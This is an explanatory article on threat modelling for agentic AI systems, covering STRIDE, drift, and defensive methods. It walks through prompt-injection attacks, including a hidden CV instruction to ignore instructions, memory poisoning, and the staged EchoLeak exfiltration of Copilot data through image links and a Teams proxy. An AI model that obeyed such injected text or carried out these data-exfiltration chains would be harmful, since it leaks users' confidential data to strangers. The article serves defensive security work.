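# Keeping threat models current for AI systems that span many services

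## What a threat model contains and what makes it go out of date

Threat modelling is the practice of examining a description of a system to find out how someone could attack or misuse it, and deciding what to do about the problems found. The resulting threat model records the system's parts and data flows, the threats to them, the countermeasures and the assumptions made. Engineers prefer to do this work at the design stage, when they can correct a flaw by redrawing a diagram instead of rebuilding a product. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a threat model can cover a program, a network, a connected device or a business process, and usually includes some assumptions that people can check again as threats change.

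A threat model needs checking because it describes one system at one time. It goes out of date as teams add features, suppliers replace components and attackers learn new methods. Drift is the growing difference between a threat model and the system or threats it describes.

### The four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains four questions that most current methods follow in some form. Shostack developed their wording between 2006 and 2014, after taking charge of threat modelling in Microsoft's process for developing secure software.

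Teams usually answer the question "What are we working on?" with a diagram. Shostack rejects "What are we building?" because it pushes a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. He also prefers "we" to "you". Separate teams often build a mobile app and the servers behind it, and each is best placed to deal with threats to its own part, so he wants each team to state whose perspective its model takes. The teams then have to work together to find attacks that run through several parts. Shostack hopes they will, but he is wary of just drawing a larger diagram, because a wider view leaves a smaller share of the analysis that anyone can act on.

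A team answers "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats, which it may collect by open discussion or with a checklist. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says each entry should identify the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the resulting effects on users and assets. It also tells teams to question their assumptions, such as that open-source components contain no malicious code or that every logged-in user means well.

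A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in four ways: mitigate the threat by making it harder to exploit, eliminate it by removing the feature that creates it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. To illustrate elimination, Shostack describes a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company would have to protect the pictures but would never use them again, so it is better off not collecting them.

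The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, ask instead whether the job was "good enough", and they value continuous refinement over a single delivery. Either question is hard to answer with a number, and in 2006 Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded in *Threat Modeling* that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. But a team can give a definite answer to one part of the question, whether the diagram matches what the engineers built, and Tufts University puts that check first.

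### Drawing the system: a support assistant

The usual drawing in a threat model is a data flow diagram, which shows a system as external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. An external entity is a person, organisation or outside system that supplies or receives data. A process is a running program, a data store is a file or database, and a data flow is data moving from one element to another. The diagram contains no decisions or loops, so it shows where data can go but not when or why.

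Threat modellers add a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, which marks where data or requests pass between parts of the system that people trust to different degrees. The edge of the public internet and the interface of a service are both trust boundaries. Requests that cross one often need authentication (proof of who is asking) and authorisation (a check that the asker is allowed to make the request), and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

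Take an invented company that runs a customer support assistant. The assistant has six nodes, and a different team owns each service.

| Node | What it is | Kind of element | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Outside sender: anyone who writes to the support address | External entity | None in the company |
| M | Mailbox | Process with a data store | Mail team |
| K | Knowledge base of help articles | Data store | Documentation team |
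| C | Customer database | Data store | Customer data team |
| A | Agent that handles the emails | Process | Assistant team |
| T | Ticket system, where staff pick up cases | Process with a data store | Support team |

Five flows connect them. O to M carries emails, and M to A carries the text of each new one. K to A carries help articles, and C to A carries the customer records the agent looks up. A to T carries the tickets the agent writes. The arrows follow the data, so a lookup in the customer database appears as C to A even though A starts it.

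The drawing is simpler than a real one should be because it omits the people who write to K and C and the staff who read T. Hernan and colleagues advise that every data store have someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. Their own first sketch of a sales reporting system showed data going into the analysis database but nobody reading it, because the customer had never mentioned the readers.

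An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is a function or outside service that an agent can call. A has three tools, which search K, look up a customer in C and open a ticket in T. This definition of an agent is close to the one in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, which describes a generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. Anthropic (2026), which develops such models, told NIST in reply that the term has no rigorous, settled definition yet.

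Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input and that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. According to David C, this can work because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, whereas a database engine can keep commands apart from data. The hidden sentence is an indirect injection because the applicant never touches the AI system and only writes something that it will later process. An email from O could do the same to A.

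This complicates the trust boundary between M and A. The assistant team can verify that a message came from the company's own mail service, but the message will still contain text that a stranger wrote.

### STRIDE, applied to the agent

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types that two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, introduced in 1999. Microsoft's reviewers at first checked every part of a diagram for all six types. They later noticed that some combinations make no sense. For example, a data store has no privilege level, so nobody can elevate its privileges. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes the resulting scheme, STRIDE-per-element.

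| Threat type | What the attacker does | Property at stake | Elements it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Acts, then denies having acted | Non-repudiation | External entities, processes, some data stores |
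| Information disclosure | Obtains data without a right to it | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Crashes or overloads the system | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights the attacker should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

The sources disagree on only one cell, the one for repudiation and data stores. Hernan and colleagues leave it out. Microsoft includes it because a data store may hold the logs that prove who did what, and an attacker can flood those logs. Shostack's 2014 textbook, as reproduced in Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, has a question mark there.

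A is a process, so all six types of threat apply to it. *Integrating threat modeling with DevOps*, by Curzi, Nevico and colleagues, suggests questions to ask of any component, which the assistant team can ask about A. For spoofing, the team asks how A proves its identity to the services it uses. If a test program has the same password for C, whoever controls that program can pose as A. For tampering, the team asks whether A validates the messages it receives. A can check an email's size and format, but it can't reliably check whether the text contains an instruction, so the team lists prompt injection under tampering.

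Repudiation is possible unless A logs which email and which lookups led to each ticket. Without that record, a sender can deny having asked for a refund and the company cannot show otherwise. For information disclosure, Curzi and colleagues ask about traffic encryption. The team should also consider the tickets themselves, since A could copy a customer's record into a ticket that staff without access to C can read. For denial of service, a few thousand very long emails might exhaust the agent's capacity.

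Elevation of privilege is the most serious of the six for this design. O has no access to C or T, but A can read one and write to the other, so a sender who steers A through an email can use A's access. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to act on their behalf. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fix this vulnerability completely.

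An entry with the four parts that Microsoft asks for might read as follows. The attacker is an outside sender. The attack needs an agent that processes unsolicited email and can open tickets. The attacker sends a message that leads the model to record a refund as already approved. Staff then pay out money on a false ticket. The team could eliminate the threat by not letting A handle refunds, or mitigate it by having staff check the order in C before they pay. A more general mitigation, which David C takes from an online discussion between two developers, is to lower the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

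The team's conclusions also rest on statements that could stop being true. Suppose it relies on three: A can read C but not change it, only employees write the articles in K, and a filter in M catches emails with instructions aimed at A. The team stores each statement as a recorded assumption, with its owner and the evidence for it. For the statement about K, the owner would be the documentation team, and the evidence would be its list of accounts with permission to edit.

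Completing the checklist for every node does not prove the system secure. Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. Hernan and colleagues add that threats often appear only when systems are joined. This limit matters more when one of the nodes is an agent.

### Three sources of drift

A working threat model can go out of date when the design changes, but also while the data flow diagram stays the same, because it contains judgements about other people's services and about what attackers can do, and these can become wrong. Microsoft's 2007 post on STRIDE-per-element described threats as permanent, meaning that a given diagram has a fixed set of them. That is a fair description of the table above, where a process is always subject to the same six types of threat, but it doesn't cover these judgements.

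The most obvious reason a threat model goes out of date is that the system itself changes. For example, the assistant team gives A a fourth tool, which updates a customer's delivery address. The diagram now needs a flow from A to C, and the first recorded assumption is false. Before the change, an injected email could at worst expose the contents of C. Now it can also alter them and have goods sent to the attacker. The assistant team owns the threat model and has everything it needs to correct it, but someone has to think of doing so.

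Permissions can go out of date less noticeably. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The organisation evaluates the agent's permissions once, at deployment. Over time, other agents start relying on its outputs, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

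Some threat models are wrong from the start rather than out of date. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to model a system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. Anything left out because a team modeled the simplified version is an error rather than drift, although someone who compares the diagram with the system a year later will have trouble telling the two apart.

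Drift can also start in something the system depends on. For example, the documentation team might let customers edit the help articles in K. A's code, tools and permissions would stay the same, but a stranger could now put text in front of the model through K as well as through M. Hernan and colleagues observed twenty years ago that combining systems tends to violate assumptions that each system's designers had made, as when a company puts a program on the internet that was not designed to be there. In A's threat model, opening K to customers is a change to a dependency, but the documentation team would count it as a change to its own system. That team's review might well approve it, because a bad edit to a help article looks like a small harm to anyone who does not know that an agent reads it.

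Changes by outside suppliers have the same effect, with less warning. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool server declare that it will notify its clients whenever it adds, removes or modifies a tool. This notice is optional, so a supplier can change an agent's abilities without announcing it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that some tools and agents load new software packages while running. In another of its scenarios, which resembles the example here, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that a ticket-sorting support agent relies on. The agent goes on using permissions that it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

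The third source, which lies outside the system and its suppliers, is attackers gaining knowledge or ability. Prompt injection is an example. The term dates from 2022, but an application that mixed strangers' text into a model's input in 2021 had the same weakness. Its designers could have listed "tampering" against that input without knowing what the attack would look like or how little skill it would take. Curzi and colleagues cite two cases from conventional software. The attack on the software company SolarWinds showed that threat models must cover how a company develops and deploys a product as well as the product itself, and the flaw in the open-source component Log4j showed that designs need to limit the exposure of such components.

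In the support assistant, the third assumption is the one at risk. Suppose the filter in M blocks emails that contain known injection phrases, and the mail team's tests in spring found that it worked. In summer, someone publishes a way of phrasing instructions that gets past it. David C considers this more or less inevitable for such filters, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. No node, flow or permission has changed, but the spring tests don't show that the filter works against the new phrasing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends threat modelling with up-to-date catalogues of attacks on AI systems and updating risk models as new malicious trends emerge. The assistant team therefore needs someone to follow published attacks and identify which recorded assumptions they contradict, because the company's change records won't show the problem.

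## What AI components and agents change in the analysis

The support assistant's diagram is harder to interpret than an ordinary program's, although both show one process in the middle with a few flows around it. An analyst can learn what a conventional process does with its input by reading its code, but process A contains a language model, so what it does depends partly on what people write to it.

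### How an agent uses the arrows in the diagram

Prompt injection works because a model can't reliably separate data from instructions. Microsoft notes that some models accept images and audio as well as text and can take instructions from them, so a screenshot attached to a support email is also an entry point.

Any flow into A may therefore also carry commands. As in a conventional system, a reviewer of the flow from K to A has to ask whether someone could corrupt the articles or read them in transit. The reviewer also has to ask who can write to K and what A could do if it followed commands in the articles. Answering those questions requires looking beyond the documentation team's service to C and T.

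The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. If the assistant team sends A a malicious email ten times without effect, the same email may still work on a later attempt. Microsoft points out that a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It advises teams to rank threats by impact and to use likelihood only to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

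An agent also chooses which flows to use. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe an agent that could respond to a single message by reading a file, running a shell command, querying a database and sending the results to an outside address. Each action crosses a different trust boundary, and the model that chooses which boundaries to cross can be manipulated through the message itself. Leath and Huang conclude that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic. This is a little overstated for the support assistant, because A has the same access to C and T every day. Only the order in which A crosses the boundaries and what it carries across them vary. The diagram can still list every permitted flow, but a reviewer has to assume that any flow might follow any other.

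An agent can cause a result that security rules forbid through a series of actions that are each allowed. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a community project on software security, warns that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. For example, an agent might fetch sensitive data with one tool and then include it in a response that can be read by someone without permission to see it.

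Memory lets an attack continue after the session in which it began. A currently starts afresh with each email. If the assistant team gave it a store of notes on past cases, an outside sender could write an email whose only effect is a note that a certain customer's refunds need no check, and A might act on the note a month later. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, an executive's AI assistant is manipulated when the executive clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a cloud supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker plants false refund policies in a memory that several customer service agents share, and the other agents apply them.

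A data flow diagram would show the notes as an ordinary data store with an arrow in each direction. It would not show that text from one sender can influence how another sender's email is handled. The delay also complicates clean-up, because deleting the malicious email or improving the filter in M would leave the note in place.

Finally, an agent acts with permissions that belong to someone else or that many people share, so the harm it can do as a confused deputy depends on whose permissions it has. Agent A uses its own account, so everyone who writes to the support address could use that account's access. Other agents act with the access of whichever employee is using them, so a stranger who steers one can use that employee's rights. OWASP adds that an agent can inherit more permissions than it needs from a user's session, and that the machine accounts many agents use may get less oversight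 than people's accounts.

A reviewer can't always find an agent's real permissions in its configuration either, because users often set them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed systems that let users decide what an agent may do. None fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Six did not define a threat model. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents from two companies. Most frequently asked for approval, and some used an AI reviewer that gave users little insight or control. People who see too many approval requests tend to grant too much, so two employees with the same agent may expose the company to quite different risks.

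### EchoLeak, flow by flow

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved all of these changes except long-term memory. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving related material from their emails, files and chats and adding it to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use this mechanism to steal data by sending a single email. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711.

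*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, but they do have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. To make that likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to employee onboarding, leave of absence and other common topics. In each section, they repeated instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image.

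The attack needed six data flows. This table combines Ravia's account with the analysis in Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*.

| Flow | What it carried | Safeguard | Why the safeguard failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to mailbox | An email with hidden instructions | Spam and malware filters | The email was only text |
| Mailbox to Copilot | The email, as material for an answer | A classifier that detects prompt injection | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
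| Company files, emails and chats to Copilot | Confidential material | Copilot can read only what the employee can read | The employee was entitled to read it |
| Copilot to the chat window | An answer with an image address containing the secret | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed a notation that puts the address on a separate line |
| Chat window to Microsoft Teams | An automatic request for the image | A list of domains from which the page may load images | Teams was on the list |
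| Teams to the attacker's server | The address, including the secret | None reported | The Teams service fetched whatever address the request contained |

The researchers reached this version in stages. At first the victim had to click a link. They replaced the link with an image, which browsers load automatically, but the list of permitted domains blocked the attacker's server. A route through SharePoint, another Microsoft service on the list, worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The route through Teams did not require this step. The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

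No known attacker used the EchoLeak flaw. GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists its exploitation as "none", so when Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit, they can only mean that it worked on a real product. It was also less novel than its discoverers suggested. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, where injected instructions make a model put private data into a link.

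Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a reviewer applying STRIDE to a similar assistant and finding nothing obviously wrong with any component. The mail system authenticates access to mailboxes, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tool connectors check permissions.

A judgement that one component is safe can depend on what other components do. A service that fetches previews from any address discloses nothing if the addresses contain no secrets. Letting an assistant read an employee's files is harmless if only the employee receives the answers. A permitted list of image sources protects the page if no service on the list forwards requests to third parties. A threat model should record these conditions as assumptions, but each concerns a component that may belong to a different team, and someone reviewing one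 component has no particular reason to check them.

This review is Schneider's reconstruction, not a record of what Microsoft's reviewers did. In the talk *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider goes further, saying that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". That is hard to accept for at least two of the six flows. The link filter missed a standard notation. The Teams address had a weakness that Reddy and Gujral classify as server-side request forgery, a familiar flaw in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chose. A careful review of either component could have found its problem without knowing about the email. Fixing either one would have closed only one exit, though, and Copilot would still have followed a stranger's instructions.

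Defences also differ in how much they depend on the model's behaviour. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions in it, which works only if the model complies. Microsoft (2025) combines detection tools, which can fail, with deterministic blocking of known methods of getting data out. The blocking works even if the model has already obeyed the attacker, but it doesn't cover methods that are still unknown.

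The support assistant could have the same problem, with data leaving by a different route. If T displays images in tickets, an injected email could make A write a ticket containing an image address with a customer's details in it. The browser of the first employee to open the ticket would then send those details to the attacker. The assistant team might reasonably conclude that A can't leak data to strangers, because it has no tool for sending anything outside the company. The support team would regard image display as a convenience in its own product, with no connection to C.

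### STRIDE on a component and on a path

Schneider's conclusion is milder than his talk's title. He writes that an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant if a reviewer applies STRIDE to each component, but not if the reviewer applies it to the attack path, which is the sequence of steps from an entry point to a harmful result. In this case, the path runs from the email to the attacker's server.

Most of the six threat types fit EchoLeak's path. An outsider obtained confidential data (information disclosure) by using an employee's access (elevation of privilege). The email changed Copilot's task (tampering), and the missing source reference made it harder to establish who was responsible (a form of repudiation). These threats are hard to see in a single component because their definitions depend on permission. Copilot had permission to read the files, and the Teams service had permission to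 fetch addresses. The sender had permission to do neither, but appears only at the start of the path.

This also answers much of Schneider's criticism that STRIDE has no category for an attacker's intent that persists in stored text, and does not handle attacks well when every function works as designed. In the example of the false note about refunds, A is allowed to write notes, so a review of the notes store finds no tampering. Tracing the path from O to the store shows that a stranger changes the company's records without permission, which is tampering by the ordinary definition.

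STRIDE doesn't provide a way to find the paths. Reviewers using the STRIDE-per-element table work through one element at a time, and the table doesn't show which sequences to examine. The assistant team can list the routes through six nodes by hand, but a company with hundreds of connected services can't, which is why later methods compute attack graphs. A path through several services also has no obvious owner. Shostack's worry about larger diagrams applies here, since each team can act on only a small part of what a path review finds.

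### Assets, layers, threat lists and paths

Several newer methods try to make cross-component attacks easier to find. They differ mainly in what a reviewer examines item by item.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), divides an AI system into eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings for the model's design and training), and the criteria and results of validation or monitoring. For each vulnerability, the reviewer records which assets it lets an attacker affect and how strongly. The method defines nine capabilities, which are levels and kinds of control over an asset. Four concern reading an asset, from seeing all of it to observing only how often the system uses it. Four concern changing an asset, and one concerns its availability.

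Capabilities spread through the system in two ways. Control over part of an asset usually gives weaker control over the whole, and control over an asset gives weaker control over anything that depends on it. In the support assistant, O can write anything in one email, so O can contribute to A's input. O can therefore influence A's output and the tickets in T. The reviewer started from assets, but the calculation still produces a simple attack path.

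Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast this with top-down methods, in which a team starts from a known attack and checks whether someone could carry it out on the product. The team has to re-examine the design for every new attack. In the Intel method, the team analyses the product once and compares each new attack with the stored capabilities. This would help with drift caused by attackers' growing knowledge. If someone publishes an attack that requires contributing text to a model's input, the assistant team can look up whether any outsider has that capability. The method also requires teams to state and justify their assumptions about suppliers' components that they can't inspect. But the saved analysis is useful only while the design stays the same, and adding a fourth tool to A would change several capabilities at once.

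MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses seven layers instead: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. A reviewer looks for threats in each layer and for chains of threats that cross layers. The layers make it harder to forget a whole part of the system, such as its logging, but they do not show which components in one layer can reach those in another, so someone still has to trace the chains.

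Leath and Huang did the tracing with a scanner that reads an agent's source code. They ran it on an example agent that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scanner found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. In the most interesting case, a user's text reached the model and the model's output reached the tools without a permission check, so a successful injection gave the attacker something close to a login on the machine. Four other findings, each of medium severity, were unchecked crossings of trust boundaries. Together they showed that the agent validated nothing between the user and the database.

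The example shows what layers can add to a list of separate findings, but it is weak evidence about accuracy. Leath develops the scanner, Huang created MAESTRO, and they do not compare the nine threats with an independent list of the agent's flaws. The scanner also covers only the first three layers. The EchoLeak attack got data out through a browser rule and a Teams service, which a scan of the assistant's own code would probably not have covered.

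OWASP's guide to agents describes 17 known threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and attempts to overwhelm human reviewers, with countermeasures for each. Teams narrow the list by answering questions, such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. The guide follows no particular method of threat modelling, partly on the grounds that methods can deter newcomers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a shorter ranking, which gives EchoLeak as an example of its first entry, agent goal hijack.

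Lists give teams shared names and ready-made countermeasures, but an attack with several steps doesn't fit well into a single entry. Ravia assigns EchoLeak to three categories of OWASP's separate Top 10 for language model applications, and Reddy and Gujral assign it to five. A team working through such a list could match prompt injection to the filter in M and the disclosure of sensitive information to A's restricted access to C, without ever asking whether an injection could cause a disclosure.

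Schneider organizes the review around attack paths. He divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. Reviewers place the system's components in these zones, list every way an attacker could get in, and follow a concrete attack from zone to zone, asking at each step what would stop it and what would happen if that control failed. They turn the most serious attacks into attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps it requires, and then look for controls that would block several branches.

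One of his examples resembles the support assistant, but with four agents. A customer hides an instruction in a request. The agent that sorts requests passes it to an agent that looks up information, which passes it to an agent that can change accounts. The last agent makes an unauthorised change because the instruction came from another agent, and a supervising agent logs the change as legitimate. Each agent has done its normal job, so monitoring them individually would reveal nothing unusual.

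Schneider also uses Willison's quick check, the "lethal trifecta". A session is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data outside. A clearly has the first two, through C and M. The third depends on how T displays tickets, so the assistant team can't complete even this short check without asking the support team.

The five zones come from Schneider's own consulting work, and he reports no comparison with other methods. As with any method based on invented scenarios, the results depend on which attacks the reviewers think of. Schneider also uses OWASP's entries to label the steps of an attack and MAESTRO's layers to check for missing parts, so a team doesn't have to choose a single unit of analysis. But only a review that follows paths would directly examine how EchoLeak's email could reach the attacker's server.

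### A trial on one company's system

Few researchers have tested AI-specific methods on working systems, but *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three to software from a small company. The researchers searched an academic database in June 2025 and narrowed 337 results to eight relevant papers. They wanted methods for generative AI that had already been tried in a case study, but had to relax the case-study requirement to get three. None of the three is described above.

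The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets such as prompts and trained models to the data flow diagram. Of the three, only ThreatFinderAI has a software tool, which draws on public catalogues of attacks.

The company's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers describe three processes as assisted by a language model, but their analysis covers four: PDF processing, email processing, customer record preparation and report generation. They applied each method to these four processes and the flows directly into and out of them, then compared the results with OWASP's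 2025 Top 10 for language model applications.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
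| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

"None" replaces two symbols in the original table, a dash and an equals sign. Both seem to mean that a method found nothing, because both appear in the row for excessive agency, a threat that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say no method found.

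ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found threats in four of the nine applicable categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework found them in three. The framework's failure to find prompt injection may be partly due to how the researchers classified threats. It includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change a model's behaviour, but the researchers assigned a threat to an OWASP category only when the match was clear.

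The methods did best at the point where outside text or data enters a model. All three missed improper output handling, where another component uses the model's output without checking it, and excessive agency, where the model has too much freedom to act without supervision. Reddy and Gujral classify EchoLeak's retrieval step as excessive agency and its outside link as insecure output handling, an earlier name for improper output handling. A team using any of these methods might therefore discover how an attack like EchoLeak gets in but not how the data gets out. The trial's scope may have contributed to this gap, because the researchers did not analyse what the remaining processes did with the models' outputs.

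The supply chain gap has a simpler explanation, which is that none of the methods has symbols or catalogue entries for dependencies such as third-party machine learning libraries and container images (packaged, ready-to-run software). The company gets its language model from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, so an important part of its system belongs to a supplier. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to represent such dependencies explicitly. They also suggest addressing excessive agency by showing where a model's flawed output could go and who is responsible for checking it.

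OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition of the list with updated rankings, drawing on research into thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency is now third, followed by supply chain risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency was previously sixth, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. One of the study's two main gaps is therefore more prominent in the new list, and any team that used the 2025 edition as its checklist needs to update it.

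The researchers also surveyed seven of the company's developers, who rated each method on a six-point scale in seven areas. ThreatFinderAI scored highest in all seven, including the effort of regular use. ADMIn scored lowest on identifying relevant threats and on fitting into existing work, perhaps because much of it concerns attacks on models and the company doesn't build its own. All three methods scored worst on threats that involve human behaviour. The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to their ticketing system.

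These ratings are first impressions, since the developers read a report on the results and did not use the methods themselves. The coverage results come from one system, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues decided which threats belonged in which category. A system whose agents can make payments or change records might produce a different pattern. The table shows the number of categories in which a method found something, rather than the number of real vulnerabilities, and there was no independent list of the system's flaws to compare it with. The researchers also did not apply ordinary STRIDE to the same diagram, so the trial can't show how much the three AI-specific methods add to STRIDE.

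## Linking separate security assessments in one graph

With six nodes, the assistant team can ask the support team how T displays tickets. A company with hundreds of services needs its assessments in a form that a program can search, so that someone reviewing one service can find what other teams concluded about the services connected to it.

In *Threat Modeling at Scale*, Siddhi and Coles of Dell Technologies treat combining several threat models into one as a core requirement for large organisations. Like Hernan and colleagues, they warn that joining systems can create new threats. They think reviewers usually miss these threats because nobody has a diagram of the whole. They give no figures, but EchoLeak fits the description. Oddly, they rate linking threats into chains as only good to have, although without it a combined model would show which services are connected but not how an attack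 gets through them.

### Nodes and edges

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. Teams can merge their assessments if they agree on a few types of nodes and edges. Seven node types are enough for the support assistant.

| Node | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | Agent A, ticket system T |
| Data | Customer record |
| Identity | The account A uses to reach C and T, with its access rights |
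| Threat | A customer's details reach a stranger through a ticket |
| Control | Staff login on T |
| Recorded assumption | "Only staff read tickets" |
| Owner | Support team |

Six types of edge connect them.

| Edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sends data to | Component | Component (the edge lists the data it carries) |
| May act as | Component | Identity |
| Threatens | Threat | Component or data |
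| Mitigates | Control | Threat |
| Relies on | Threat or assumption | Assumption or control |
| Owns | Owner | Any other node |

A "relies on" edge can start at a threat because the team stores its decision about the threat there, and that decision may depend on something being true.

The components and identities, with the edges "sends data to" and "may act as", form the system graph, a machine-readable map of data flows and permissions. The remaining nodes record judgements about that map. Keeping the two separate helps because a judgement can become wrong while the map stays the same, as with the filter in M. Programs can also collect much of the map automatically, but people have to supply most of the judgements.

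Identities need their own nodes because several components may share an identity. If a test program has the password to A's account, both A and the test program have a "may act as" edge to the account's node. The assistant team's data flow diagram would not show the test program.

A graph is more convenient than ordinary tables for questions that require following an unknown number of links, such as which outsiders can influence what A writes, though tables could hold the same records. Dethernety, an open-source threat modelling tool, keeps components, flows, boundaries and controls in a graph database to let users trace attack paths and dependencies across a whole architecture.

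### Connecting a system to goals, threats and controls

Even a single assessment combines several kinds of information, often from different people. *Automatic Generation of Security Argument Graphs* (Tippenhauer, Temple and colleagues, 2014) joins information about the security goal, the system and the attacker in a security argument graph. The graph shows what must be true for the system to meet its goal and which attacks could prevent that.

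Their program starts with one node for the goal, such as keeping a process available. It attaches the last step of the process, then the steps before it, and then the actor that carries out each step. Next, it replaces the abstract actors with actual devices and divides each device into parts, such as hardware and software. Finally, it adds attacks on those parts and what an attacker would need for each, such as access to a server room.

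Each addition follows a template, which is a rule about what to attach to a given type of node. Formally, a graph is a triple ⟨V, E, l⟩ of nodes, edges and labels. A template produces a small graph with nodes V′ and edges E′ around one existing node, and the program replaces the old graph with one that has nodes V ∪ V′ and edges E ∪ E′. A union keeps only one copy of identical nodes, so two branches that need the same device automatically share a single node for it.

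Tippenhauer and colleagues tried this on a process that controls voltage in a power grid. Their tool produced a graph of about 50 nodes in less than a second, and the graph showed that three separate steps depended on one central management system. But the trial covered only one process and one goal, each attack had only one step, and the researchers did not test whether analysts find more problems with the graph than without it.

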